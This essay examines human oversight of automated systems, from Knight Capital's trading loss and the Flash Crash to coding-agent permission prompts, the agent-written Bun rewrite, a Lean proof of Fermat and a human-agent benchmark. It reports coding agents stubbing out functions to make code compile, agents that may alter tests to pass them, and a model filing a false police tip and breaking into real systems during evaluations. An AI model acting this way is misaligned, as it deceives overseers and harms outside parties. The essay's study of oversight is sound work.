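| 45 minutes | $460 million |

The losses did not build up at a constant rate. The failed repair probably sped them up, and the final figure depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares. But the average is accurate enough to show why Knight should have stopped the system before trying to diagnose the fault.

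Suppose staff think there is a probability q that a fault is real. If it is, each minute of trading loses L. Stopping costs S a minute in lost business. They should stop if

q · L > S

If L is $10.2 million and S is, say, $50,000, they should stop as soon as they think there is a one-in-200 chance of a real fault. They can decide this without knowing what the fault is, but they need a rough estimate of L, which was hard to get because Knight's monitoring screen was slow.

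An automatic limit would have stopped the router much faster. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, which grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If the router had enforced the account's $2 million limit, it would have stopped in less than a second, and at the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $140,000. Even a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped it after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

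### What people can do beforehand

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already required such limits in its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must set credit and capital limits in advance, and its systems must block orders that would exceed them, as well as orders that have the wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates. Since 2018, EU rules have required a person chosen by senior management to authorise every new trading algorithm and every substantial change to one. Firms must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders.

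These rules give people several jobs, most of which they finish before trading starts.

| Job | What the person does | What went wrong at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Chooses the largest acceptable order, position or loss, which software then enforces | The account had a limit, but no software enforced it |
| Testing | Checks how the system behaves after a change and under stress | Nobody retested Power Peg after the change in 2005 |
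| Authorising changes | Confirms that an update is complete and safe to use | Nobody checked the technician's work |
| Using a stop control | Cancels orders and blocks new ones | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router |

Only the last job requires someone to act while the system is trading, and even that person can diagnose the problem later. The other jobs suit people well because a person can spend an hour choosing a limit that software will apply in a fraction of a second. A car that stops by itself when its driver doesn't respond follows the same principle.

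People can still do a job badly when they do it in advance. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes. It fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send bad orders. The market access rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements. All nine believed that Knight complied with the rule, but their signatures added no control. The reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so none of the signers had the relevant information.

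Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, includes among its lessons for other brokers that a system needs controls that halt it when it behaves abnormally.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

Exchanges can also stop trading automatically. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly investigated the crash. Their account, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), begins with a nervous market and one very large sale.

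An investment company was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price. High-frequency traders, whose programs typically hold a position only briefly, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. This increased the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster.

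At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the futures exchange's software detected that the next trades could move the price too far and paused trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the futures price was at its lowest at that moment and then started to rise. According to the official account, selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause and more buyers came forward.

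Five seconds is not long enough for a person to work out why a market is falling. If the pause worked, it did so by letting traders and their programs place new orders before the next trade, but one recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

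People still disagree about what caused the crash:

- CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton argued in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. The market was already anxious about Europe and short of buyers when the large sale sent it "into shock".
- The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had been disruptive. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it pointed out that the futures had risen during part of its sale.
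- In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors used the exchange's detailed records to argue that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, since they traded in the same way as on the three previous days.
- In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he never meant to complete. It is doubtful that his orders caused it.

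The official explanation and Kirilenko's are compatible, because traders who behave as usual can still pass on a shock that someone else started. The exchange's software could stop the market before anyone had explained the shock, whereas Knight's staff tried to find the cause of their own problem first.

### Price bands and trading halts

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for halting trading in individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), all US exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Price bands, outside which trades cannot take place, began to replace this rule in 2013. For most large companies' shares, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share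 pauses for five minutes.

Larger halts apply to the whole market. Except near the close, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% during a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. People chose these thresholds in advance, so nobody has to judge during a crash whether the fall is bad enough to stop trading.

Such halts protect the market from sudden price changes, but they do little to protect a firm from a fault like Knight's. The company's orders contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 shares involved, but a price can move that far over 45 minutes and stay within its permitted band, because the band moves with it. A firm can also lose large sums at normal prices. So it needs its own limits on orders and positions too.

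### When stopping does harm

A cautious rule for stopping a system produces many false alarms. If Knight's staff had stopped the router whenever the chance of a real fault reached one in 200, 199 of every 200 stops at that threshold would have been unnecessary. The stops might still have been worth the cost, but customers would have complained, and whoever restarted the router would have become used to finding nothing wrong. Restarting the router is a good job for a person because the losses from new trades have stopped, but it is a safeguard only if the person checks the system properly each time.

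Stopping also doesn't undo any trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Its losses could have kept growing if prices had moved against it. Even a system that is working correctly may be halfway through a pair of trades that balance each other, such as buying one share and selling a similar one. Stopping after the first trade exposes the firm to a risk it had planned to avoid.

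A stop in one place can make things worse elsewhere. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this made the disruption worse. Many trading firms also had programs that paused automatically after a large price move so that people could assess the situation. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market. According to the official account, more than 20,000 trades took place between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Much of this trading happened after the futures had begun to recover.

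Traders may also rush to sell if they expect a halt, which can bring it on sooner. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after 7%. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within minutes. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days. Setting the two thresholds so close together gave investors a strong incentive to sell quickly, but they had other reasons to sell that week, so the halts were not necessarily the main cause.

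### A stop control for AI traders

Regulators are now considering how to stop AI agents that trade. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. If many agents respond to the same event in the same way, they could make a market fall faster. The Bank is running simulations with other institutions to find out which design features cause this herding.

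Breeden suggested that markets might need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. She considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for a kill switch. A manual switch would help with a fault that develops over several minutes, as at Knight. In a fall like the one in May 2010, it could be too late for a useful pause by the time a person understood the request to press the switch, so the first stop would have to be automatic.

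Agents that behave alike could also stop trading at the same time. In November 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee again raised the danger of agents responding to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that AI agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). If every firm gave its agents the same loss limit, the agents might all withdraw at once, as many programs did in the Flash Crash. Regulators therefore need to test many firms' loss limits together, as well as check that each firm has one.

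In the United States, the CFTC scheduled a public discussion for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules apply to trades by autonomous agents, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The EU's position is clearer. In February 2026 its markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued non-binding guidance on trading algorithms, including those that use AI, covering testing, governance and the checks that software makes before sending an order. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading can still count as algorithmic when a person intervenes. A firm therefore cannot escape the rules on limits and testing by adding a person to the process. Companies that use coding agents set similar limits through permissions, but they often also ask a person to approve individual actions.

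## Coding agents: approving actions and reviewing work at scale

A coding agent works on software by reading files, changing them and running commands. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, has normally shown its user a permission prompt before changing a file or running a command. The user can accept, refuse, or grant a standing permission, which lets the agent take the same kind of action again without another prompt. For example, someone might let it run the project's tests at any time but want to see every command that deletes files.

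The prompt makes the user an approver. Unlike Knight's staff, the user has time to think before anything happens, because the agent waits for an answer. The user also sees the exact command and can refuse it with a keystroke. But the user's attention tends to run out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem as "approval fatigue," in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after enough clicking.

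### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. But when the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time.

Many people also stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any code in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

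Users of Electric Elves also set rules in advance, such as a ban on lunchtime meetings. That ban forbade something specific, whereas a rule that lets a coding agent run any Python program permits actions that nobody has thought of yet.

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026). New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% by about the 750th session (The Decoder). Anthropic describes a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that the product asks for approval of every action by default. Part of the shift may therefore come from people who always wanted fewer prompts but took a while to change the settings.

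Someone who lets the agent run can still interrupt it, so they have moved from approver to monitor. This could be an improvement if they watch the risky parts and ignore the rest. However, The Decoder reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones, although they have given up many of their chances to refuse an action. The laboratory studies of monitoring give little reason to expect that they notice every action they would have refused.

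All these numbers describe one company's product. Anthropic published the 97% figure to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly. The same article says that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, engineers who were tired of prompts had been turning to a mode that skips the checks.

### What a 97% approval rate proves

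On its own, a high approval rate proves very little. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them. Let b be the share of commands that are dangerous, d the share of those that the user refuses, and r the share of harmless commands that the user refuses for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. Then

approval rate = 1 − b · d − (1 − b) · r

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and r is 3%. A user who catches every dangerous command approves 96.90% of prompts, while a user who catches 13.6% of them approves 96.99%. A company could not tell from these approval rates which user is a good safeguard and which is close to useless.

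The 39% rejection rate for plans has the same weakness, since it doesn't measure whether people reject the right ones, but it does show that users are willing to say no. Plans give users more to disagree with because they are written in ordinary language and concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. A rejected plan may also just be the start of a discussion.

Planted faults are a better test. Anthropic had a research vendor try them on 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

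| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column suggests that people are a weak second line of defence. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. The dangerous commands that software misses are probably hard for people to recognise too, at least when they are clicking through prompts.

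Testers also got worse as the session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses 5% of them stops one dangerous command per 20,000 prompts on average.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real developers may be more careful. But developers also answer these prompts every day, often in the middle of other work, which may make them less careful. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

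In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People caught 13.6% of clear dangers in a test, but reviewing three important changes a day is a different job from answering 200 prompts.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Approving each action becomes unworkable when there are dozens of agents. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used about 64 agents at a time to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, which Sumner created and Anthropic bought in December 2025. Many of Bun's bugs came from memory-handling mistakes, and Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

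Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that coding agents translated the old version of Bun, which had 535,496 lines not counting comments, in 11 days. That is an average of about 48,700 lines a day. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines to the project.

A person working eight hours a day would have to read 101 lines a minute to get through the old code once in that time, and 191 a minute to get through the million new lines. Reading the new code at five seconds a line would take 175 working days and still leave no time to think about how one part affects another. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand.

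### What the engineer did instead

Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side, but he did not try to read all of it. He put most of his effort into the instructions and the checks. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Claude turned this discussion into a written guide, and other agents documented how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

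One agent translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent made the corrections. This setup gave the reviewers some independence, though all the agents ran on the same model and could miss the same mistakes.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output for signs that the process was going wrong. When he found a problem, he usually changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work:

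- Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a copy of the project began to undo one another's changes. He banned the commands responsible.
- When he asked them to make the code compile, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the problem had stopped.

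Setting rules for the agents gives a person more power than reviewing their work. A reviewer who spots an empty function fixes one function, whereas Sumner's new rule applied to every later change by all the agents. A bad rule would have spread just as widely.

The most important check was Bun's large set of tests, which existed before the project began. They were written in a different language from the program itself, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, they made almost 1.4 million comparisons between what the program did and what it should do. Sumner merged the new code into the main project only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. No test had been skipped or deleted.

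Engineers could still stop the rollout after merging the new Bun. Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge, and in early July the general release was still available only as a preview. Engineers therefore had weeks to find an error in the merged code before it reached most users, and they could fix it or go back to the old version, whereas in Tempe there were only a few seconds to act.

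### The errors that got through

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs the translation had introduced, and his team had fixed all of them. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. The count of 19 leaves out any bugs nobody had noticed yet, but on these numbers the translation made Bun more reliable.

Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig assertions, which check that something is true as the program runs, were active in every version. The agents used a kind of Rust assertion that runs in test versions but is left out of the version people install. One of these assertions also added a file to a list, so the installed version stopped adding it, which broke a tool for web developers. A person comparing the Zig and Rust lines could easily have approved the change because the lines were almost identical.

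Another fault would have been easier to catch. An agent had set a limit to a temporary value and left a comment saying that a later stage would replace it, but none did. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects ran into the limit. Anyone who read the comment would have known to ask about it, but they would have had to find it among a million new lines.

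Rust makes it easier to decide where to look. About 4% of the new code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee that the program handles memory correctly. That is about 27,000 lines, which a person could read in a working week at five seconds a line. But the marking covers only memory errors and would not have revealed either of the faults above.

The developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, calls it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" (Willison (2026)). The project was also unusually well suited to this way of working, because the old program defined the correct behaviour, the tests could check for it, and the engineer in charge had written the old program.

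### A proof that a computer can check

Tests run a program only on examples, so they can miss errors that occur on other inputs. A proof assistant avoids this gap by checking every step of a mathematical argument. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

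People had found this proof very hard to check. The British mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it. The version he published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

The new proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days and proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way, an average of one every 31 seconds. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to work on next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

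| | Bun | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| New lines | 1 million | 13 million |
| Lines per day | 92,000 | 1.2 million |
| Reading time for one person, at five seconds a line | 175 working days | About nine years |
| Main check on the result | Tests of the program's behaviour | Lean's check of every step |
| What people still had to judge | Whether the tests and rules were good enough | Whether the statement was the right one |

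The agents failed in their early attempts because they lost track of one another's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that divides a large proof into small statements and records which statements depend on which. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind the platform, says that people and AI agents can work on these statements in parallel.

Few systems have roles so close to interchangeable. Lean accepts any valid proof, so a person can supply one in place of an agent without the rest of the team needing templates or a new way of communicating. Yet a mathematician who took over one of the agents' tasks would have gained no control over the project, because Lean already rejected invalid steps from everyone and one person could have supplied only a tiny share of the 30,300 theorems.

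People could control the statement of the theorem. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but it cannot check whether the conclusion is the one its users had in mind. For instance, in Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore be valid in Lean but mean something that no mathematician intended.

Checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was a small job, and nobody had to read the proof's 13 million lines to know that the theorem was proved. A program confirmed that the proof's final statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, and that statement is short enough for a mathematician to check by eye. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who started a community project in 2024 to write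 a Lean proof of the theorem, at first dismissed the sender of an email about the result as a crank. After reviewing the proof, he told Anthropic that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

The thousands of definitions inside the proof need less scrutiny than one might expect. If an agent had defined some advanced concept in an odd way, the final theorem would still be true, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. But anyone reusing that part of the proof would have to check that the definition suits their purpose.

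Two months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with 1,000 agents and nobody steering them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours and their proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one. The agents started with 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the proof route and 47 theorems from the earlier proof. So within two months, nobody had to direct the agents during the run, but somebody still had to decide what they should prove.

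Most software has no equivalent of Fermat's one-line statement. The supplier-payment company wants to pay real suppliers what it owes them. A proof checker could verify that the agents never pay more than the invoiced amount, but not whether the invoice or the account number came from a fraudster.

### Mistakes that nobody found for months

When people can't review agents' actions beforehand, they can search the logs afterwards. A case from Philadelphia shows how long this may take. The agent was using websites instead of writing code, but the problem is the same.

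On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there suggesting that it might have information about a case (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police did not learn of this for 81 days, until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

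The tip did no apparent harm, because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. But if the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on it before anyone at Anthropic knew that it existed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), too many for anyone to read, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the software that chose which transcripts to examine had left some out. Staff found the omitted transcripts in August while preparing material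 for METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 years of full-time work. People now have to rely on one AI system to select which of another's actions they look at, which makes their review somewhat less independent.

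Late review can still stop a mistake from recurring, even though it can't take back a message that somebody has already read, and Anthropic says it is changing how it trains its models. The harm from the delay depends on how often the mistake recurs. An agent that makes it once a week will make it 11 times in 81 days, and a thousand such agents will make it more than 11,000 times.

### More influence or less understanding

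These cases can be read as people moving to roles where they have more influence. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, argues for this in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026). He thinks people should decide what to build and how good it has to be, and later judge the evidence and the risks. They should read code where the automatic checks are weak or a mistake would be serious. Sumner worked roughly like this, and his rule about long comments did more than correcting files himself could have.

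Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a team with a large backlog that gave its agents more independence gradually. The team at first reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that needed a person. It then taught the agents to bring such decisions to people and to handle more of the rest alone. Some teams also limit how much agents may do in a day, so that people can keep up with reviewing and don't lose their own skills. A daily limit is one of the few measures that directly reduce the number of requests, but it gives up some of the speed companies want from agents.

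The other reading is that people no longer know what they are accepting, and Osmani also gives the best example of this. He merged a feature that let users mark favourites because the tests passed and it seemed to work in his browser. A few days later he wanted to change a small detail and found that he couldn't explain how the feature worked, even though it was his own project and he had approved the change. He had to go through the code step by step before he could tell the agent what to do.

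He has also typed a request for a dark colour scheme into the wrong project while running several agents at once, and an agent began to build it. A person who directs many agents can also make mistakes, and the agents will act on them quickly.

Both readings are right about different kinds of work. People can reasonably accept code they haven't read if something they do understand would reveal a mistake. For the Fermat proof this was a one-line statement, and for Bun it was a set of tests that predated the agents. Osmani's feature was new, so only the agent's own work and a quick look in the browser defined what it should do. Passing tests are weaker evidence in such a case because, as Osmani warns, an agent may have changed a test to make it pass.

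The optimistic reading also relies on knowledge that people gained by doing the work. Sumner had been writing Bun by hand since 2021, and could recognise a bad translation because he knew what the original did. An engineer who joins the project now may never write much of it. Bainbridge saw the same problem in industrial plants, where the first generation of monitors had been manual operators but later generations would lack that experience.

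A company could test which reading applies to its own staff. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to find out how well people review single actions. A company could also plant a subtle fault in a plan or a finished change, then ask the person who approved it to explain how the change works. This would show whether people do any better in the roles to which their judgement has supposedly moved.

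## Language-model teams with a human member: a benchmark and an X-ray laboratory

In coding tools, the user is usually outside the team of language models, giving it instructions and answering its prompts. Some newer software makes the user a member of the team. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework of this kind and 397 tasks for testing it.

The framework represents a team as a graph. Each node is a person or an agent, and both have the same attributes: responsibilities, abilities, the tools they may use and the information they can see. Each connection specifies how one node may interact with another, such as by sending messages, delegating work, supervising or handing over a task. A designer could therefore describe a human reviewer at the supplier-payment company in the same terms as an agent. However, the graph does not guarantee that the person can work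 as fast as the other nodes require.

People and agents interact through three channels:

- Clarification supplies missing information before the agent commits to a plan or an action.
- Feedback corrects something the agent has already produced.
- Control settles whether an action goes ahead, in what form, and who performs it.

The instruction "Do not send that message" is control if the message is waiting to be sent, while a complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback. An agent that uses a channel pauses until the software returns an answer.

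*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes something similar for companies that run many agents. A company would run one shared component instead of writing approval steps into every workflow. The component would determine when to involve a person, whom to involve, what to ask, and how to reach them, such as by text message or email. This would make the rules more consistent and easier to audit. Cheng and Cheng point out that people are not interchangeable even with one another, since a payment may need a particular manager's approval. They also suggest that repeated approvals of similar actions may show that a company can safely automate them. This inference is risky because people may approve requests without reading them, as users of coding agents do.

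### One airline booking, three levels of involvement

Wu and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a customer who wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights a day later. The customer's opening request doesn't mention cabin class.

- With full autonomy, the agent looks up the booking and asks nothing. It keeps the original business-class cabin and changes the booking without authorisation, so it fails on both counts.
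- In an "equal partnership", the agent asks about the cabin and the flights, shows the customer what it has found, and gets authorisation before making the change. The new booking is correct.
- When the person leads and the agent assists, the conversation also covers the airport, the price and the dates, and the agent asks permission even to read the booking. The result is the same, but it takes 50% more turns.

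In the experiments, the person at the "equal partnership" level mostly just answered the agent's requests for advice and approval. Nobody had to notice a problem unprompted or take over half-finished work, so the name overstates the person's role.

The example also makes the airline results look better than they were. GPT-4.1 completed five of the 31 airline tasks on its own and three with a person. The published rates imply that, with a person, it completed two tasks it had failed alone and failed four it had completed alone, though average partial credit rose from 46% to 57%. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, some of this may be chance.

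### What the person added

Wu and colleagues tested five models on tasks in retail, telecoms, air travel, coding, research and bargaining. Equal partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over full autonomy. The table averages each model's results over the six fields.

| Model | Change in success rate (points) | Change in partial credit (points) | Failures rescued |
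|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 | +20.5 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +13.7 | +19.2 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | +10.3 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | +7.0 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2 | +0.5 | Under 1% |

A model can make poor use of a human partner in more than one way. Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal in 87% of the research tasks but seldom consulted the person, and none of its proposals passed. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, received plenty of human input on the coding tasks but produced something usable in only 36% of them.

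The gains are weaker evidence about control than they seem. In many of the tasks, the agent lacks information that only the person has, such as which cabin they want, so the comparison partly measures how much an agent benefits from being able to ask. Asking is valuable, but a person who can supply a missing preference may not be able to catch a mistake.

On the 35 tasks that required authorisation, equal partnership raised the safety rate by 26.9 points on average, but the way safety was measured limits what this result shows. A task counted as safe if the agent took no protected action without prior approval. Under full autonomy, nobody was available to give approval, so a task counted as unsafe if the agent took any protected action. With a person present, the measure checked whether the agent had approval, but not whether the approval was wise. For example, even the professional testers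 who approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions would have scored well on it.

GPT-4.1 stayed safe on 51% of these tasks when it could only ask for clarification, on 54% when it could only receive feedback, and on all of them when it had only the control channel. A company that wants an agent to get permission should therefore give it a specific way to do so rather than rely on general conversation with a person.

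### Help at the wrong time

In the coding and research tasks, Wu and colleagues also tested having the person take more initiative by volunteering relevant information at a fixed point in each task, without waiting for a question. GPT-4.1's success rate in coding was 39% alone, 52% in equal partnership and 63.5% with the extra initiative. In research, the rates were 13%, 67% and 70%.

The averages combine gains and losses. With the extra initiative, teams completed 27 tasks they had failed under equal partnership, but failed 13 they had previously completed. Coding accounted for 19 of the gains and 6 of the losses, and research for 8 gains and 7 losses. A language model reviewed the 13 losses and attributed seven to help that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input. It judged none of the help misleading, so even correct information seems able to derail an agent. However,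 a slightly different prompt can change the outcome of a borderline task, so some of these gains and losses may have had little to do with the quality of the help.

The kind of input mattered too. The next table covers the tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed alone and shows the share it completed when it could use one channel or all three.

| What made the task difficult | Clarification | Feedback | Control | All three |
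|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person had facts the agent lacked | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| The person had unstated requirements | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people had different wishes | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| The work needed repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changed partway through | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

Clarification helped most when the agent needed to learn something before it committed to a solution, and feedback helped most when there was already something to correct. All three channels together worked better than the best single channel only when the goal changed. Wu and colleagues suspect that extra channels can add redundant or badly timed exchanges. Some of the gaps are tiny in absolute terms. The percentages in the last row would fit a sample of nine tasks, which would make the difference between 33% and 44% a single task.

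The person's character made a large difference in some fields. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated person three characters in each field while keeping the facts and permissions the same. In coding, for example, these were a novice who said little, a detailed senior reviewer and someone in a great hurry. The gap in success rate between the best and worst character was 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but under 7 in each of the three customer-service fields. The person's share of the steps changed by at most four points, so a company that logged only how much its people took part would miss these differences in success.

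### A language model played the person

No people took part in these tasks, and GPT-4.1 normally played the human member. The benchmark therefore could not test fatigue, automation bias or slow replies, which caused most of the trouble in the cases with real people. The five models used as agents were also old, dating from 2024 or 2025. Today's agents would need less help with the coding itself, but people would still have to tell them what they prefer.

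Wu and colleagues tested four different models as the simulated person on 60 of the tasks. GPT-4.1 succeeded 15% of the time alone and between 27% and 40% of the time with a simulated person, depending on which model played the part. Human reviewers judged 79 of the scenarios for realism and quality, and 91% passed, but the reviewers did not check whether the simulated people behaved like real ones.

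*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses the term "substitution thesis" for the idea that agents can stand in for human participants in research, which is the reverse of the interchangeability claim. It cites earlier work showing that simulated populations can match people's average opinions but vary far less than people do. This is a serious weakness in a study of control, where the slowest and least attentive people matter most, as when drivers have to take back control of a car.

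*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) ran simulated participants through human studies trial by trial, then applied the original study's statistical analysis to their answers. The match with real people's results was limited and inconsistent, and neither larger models nor simple combinations of models reliably improved it.

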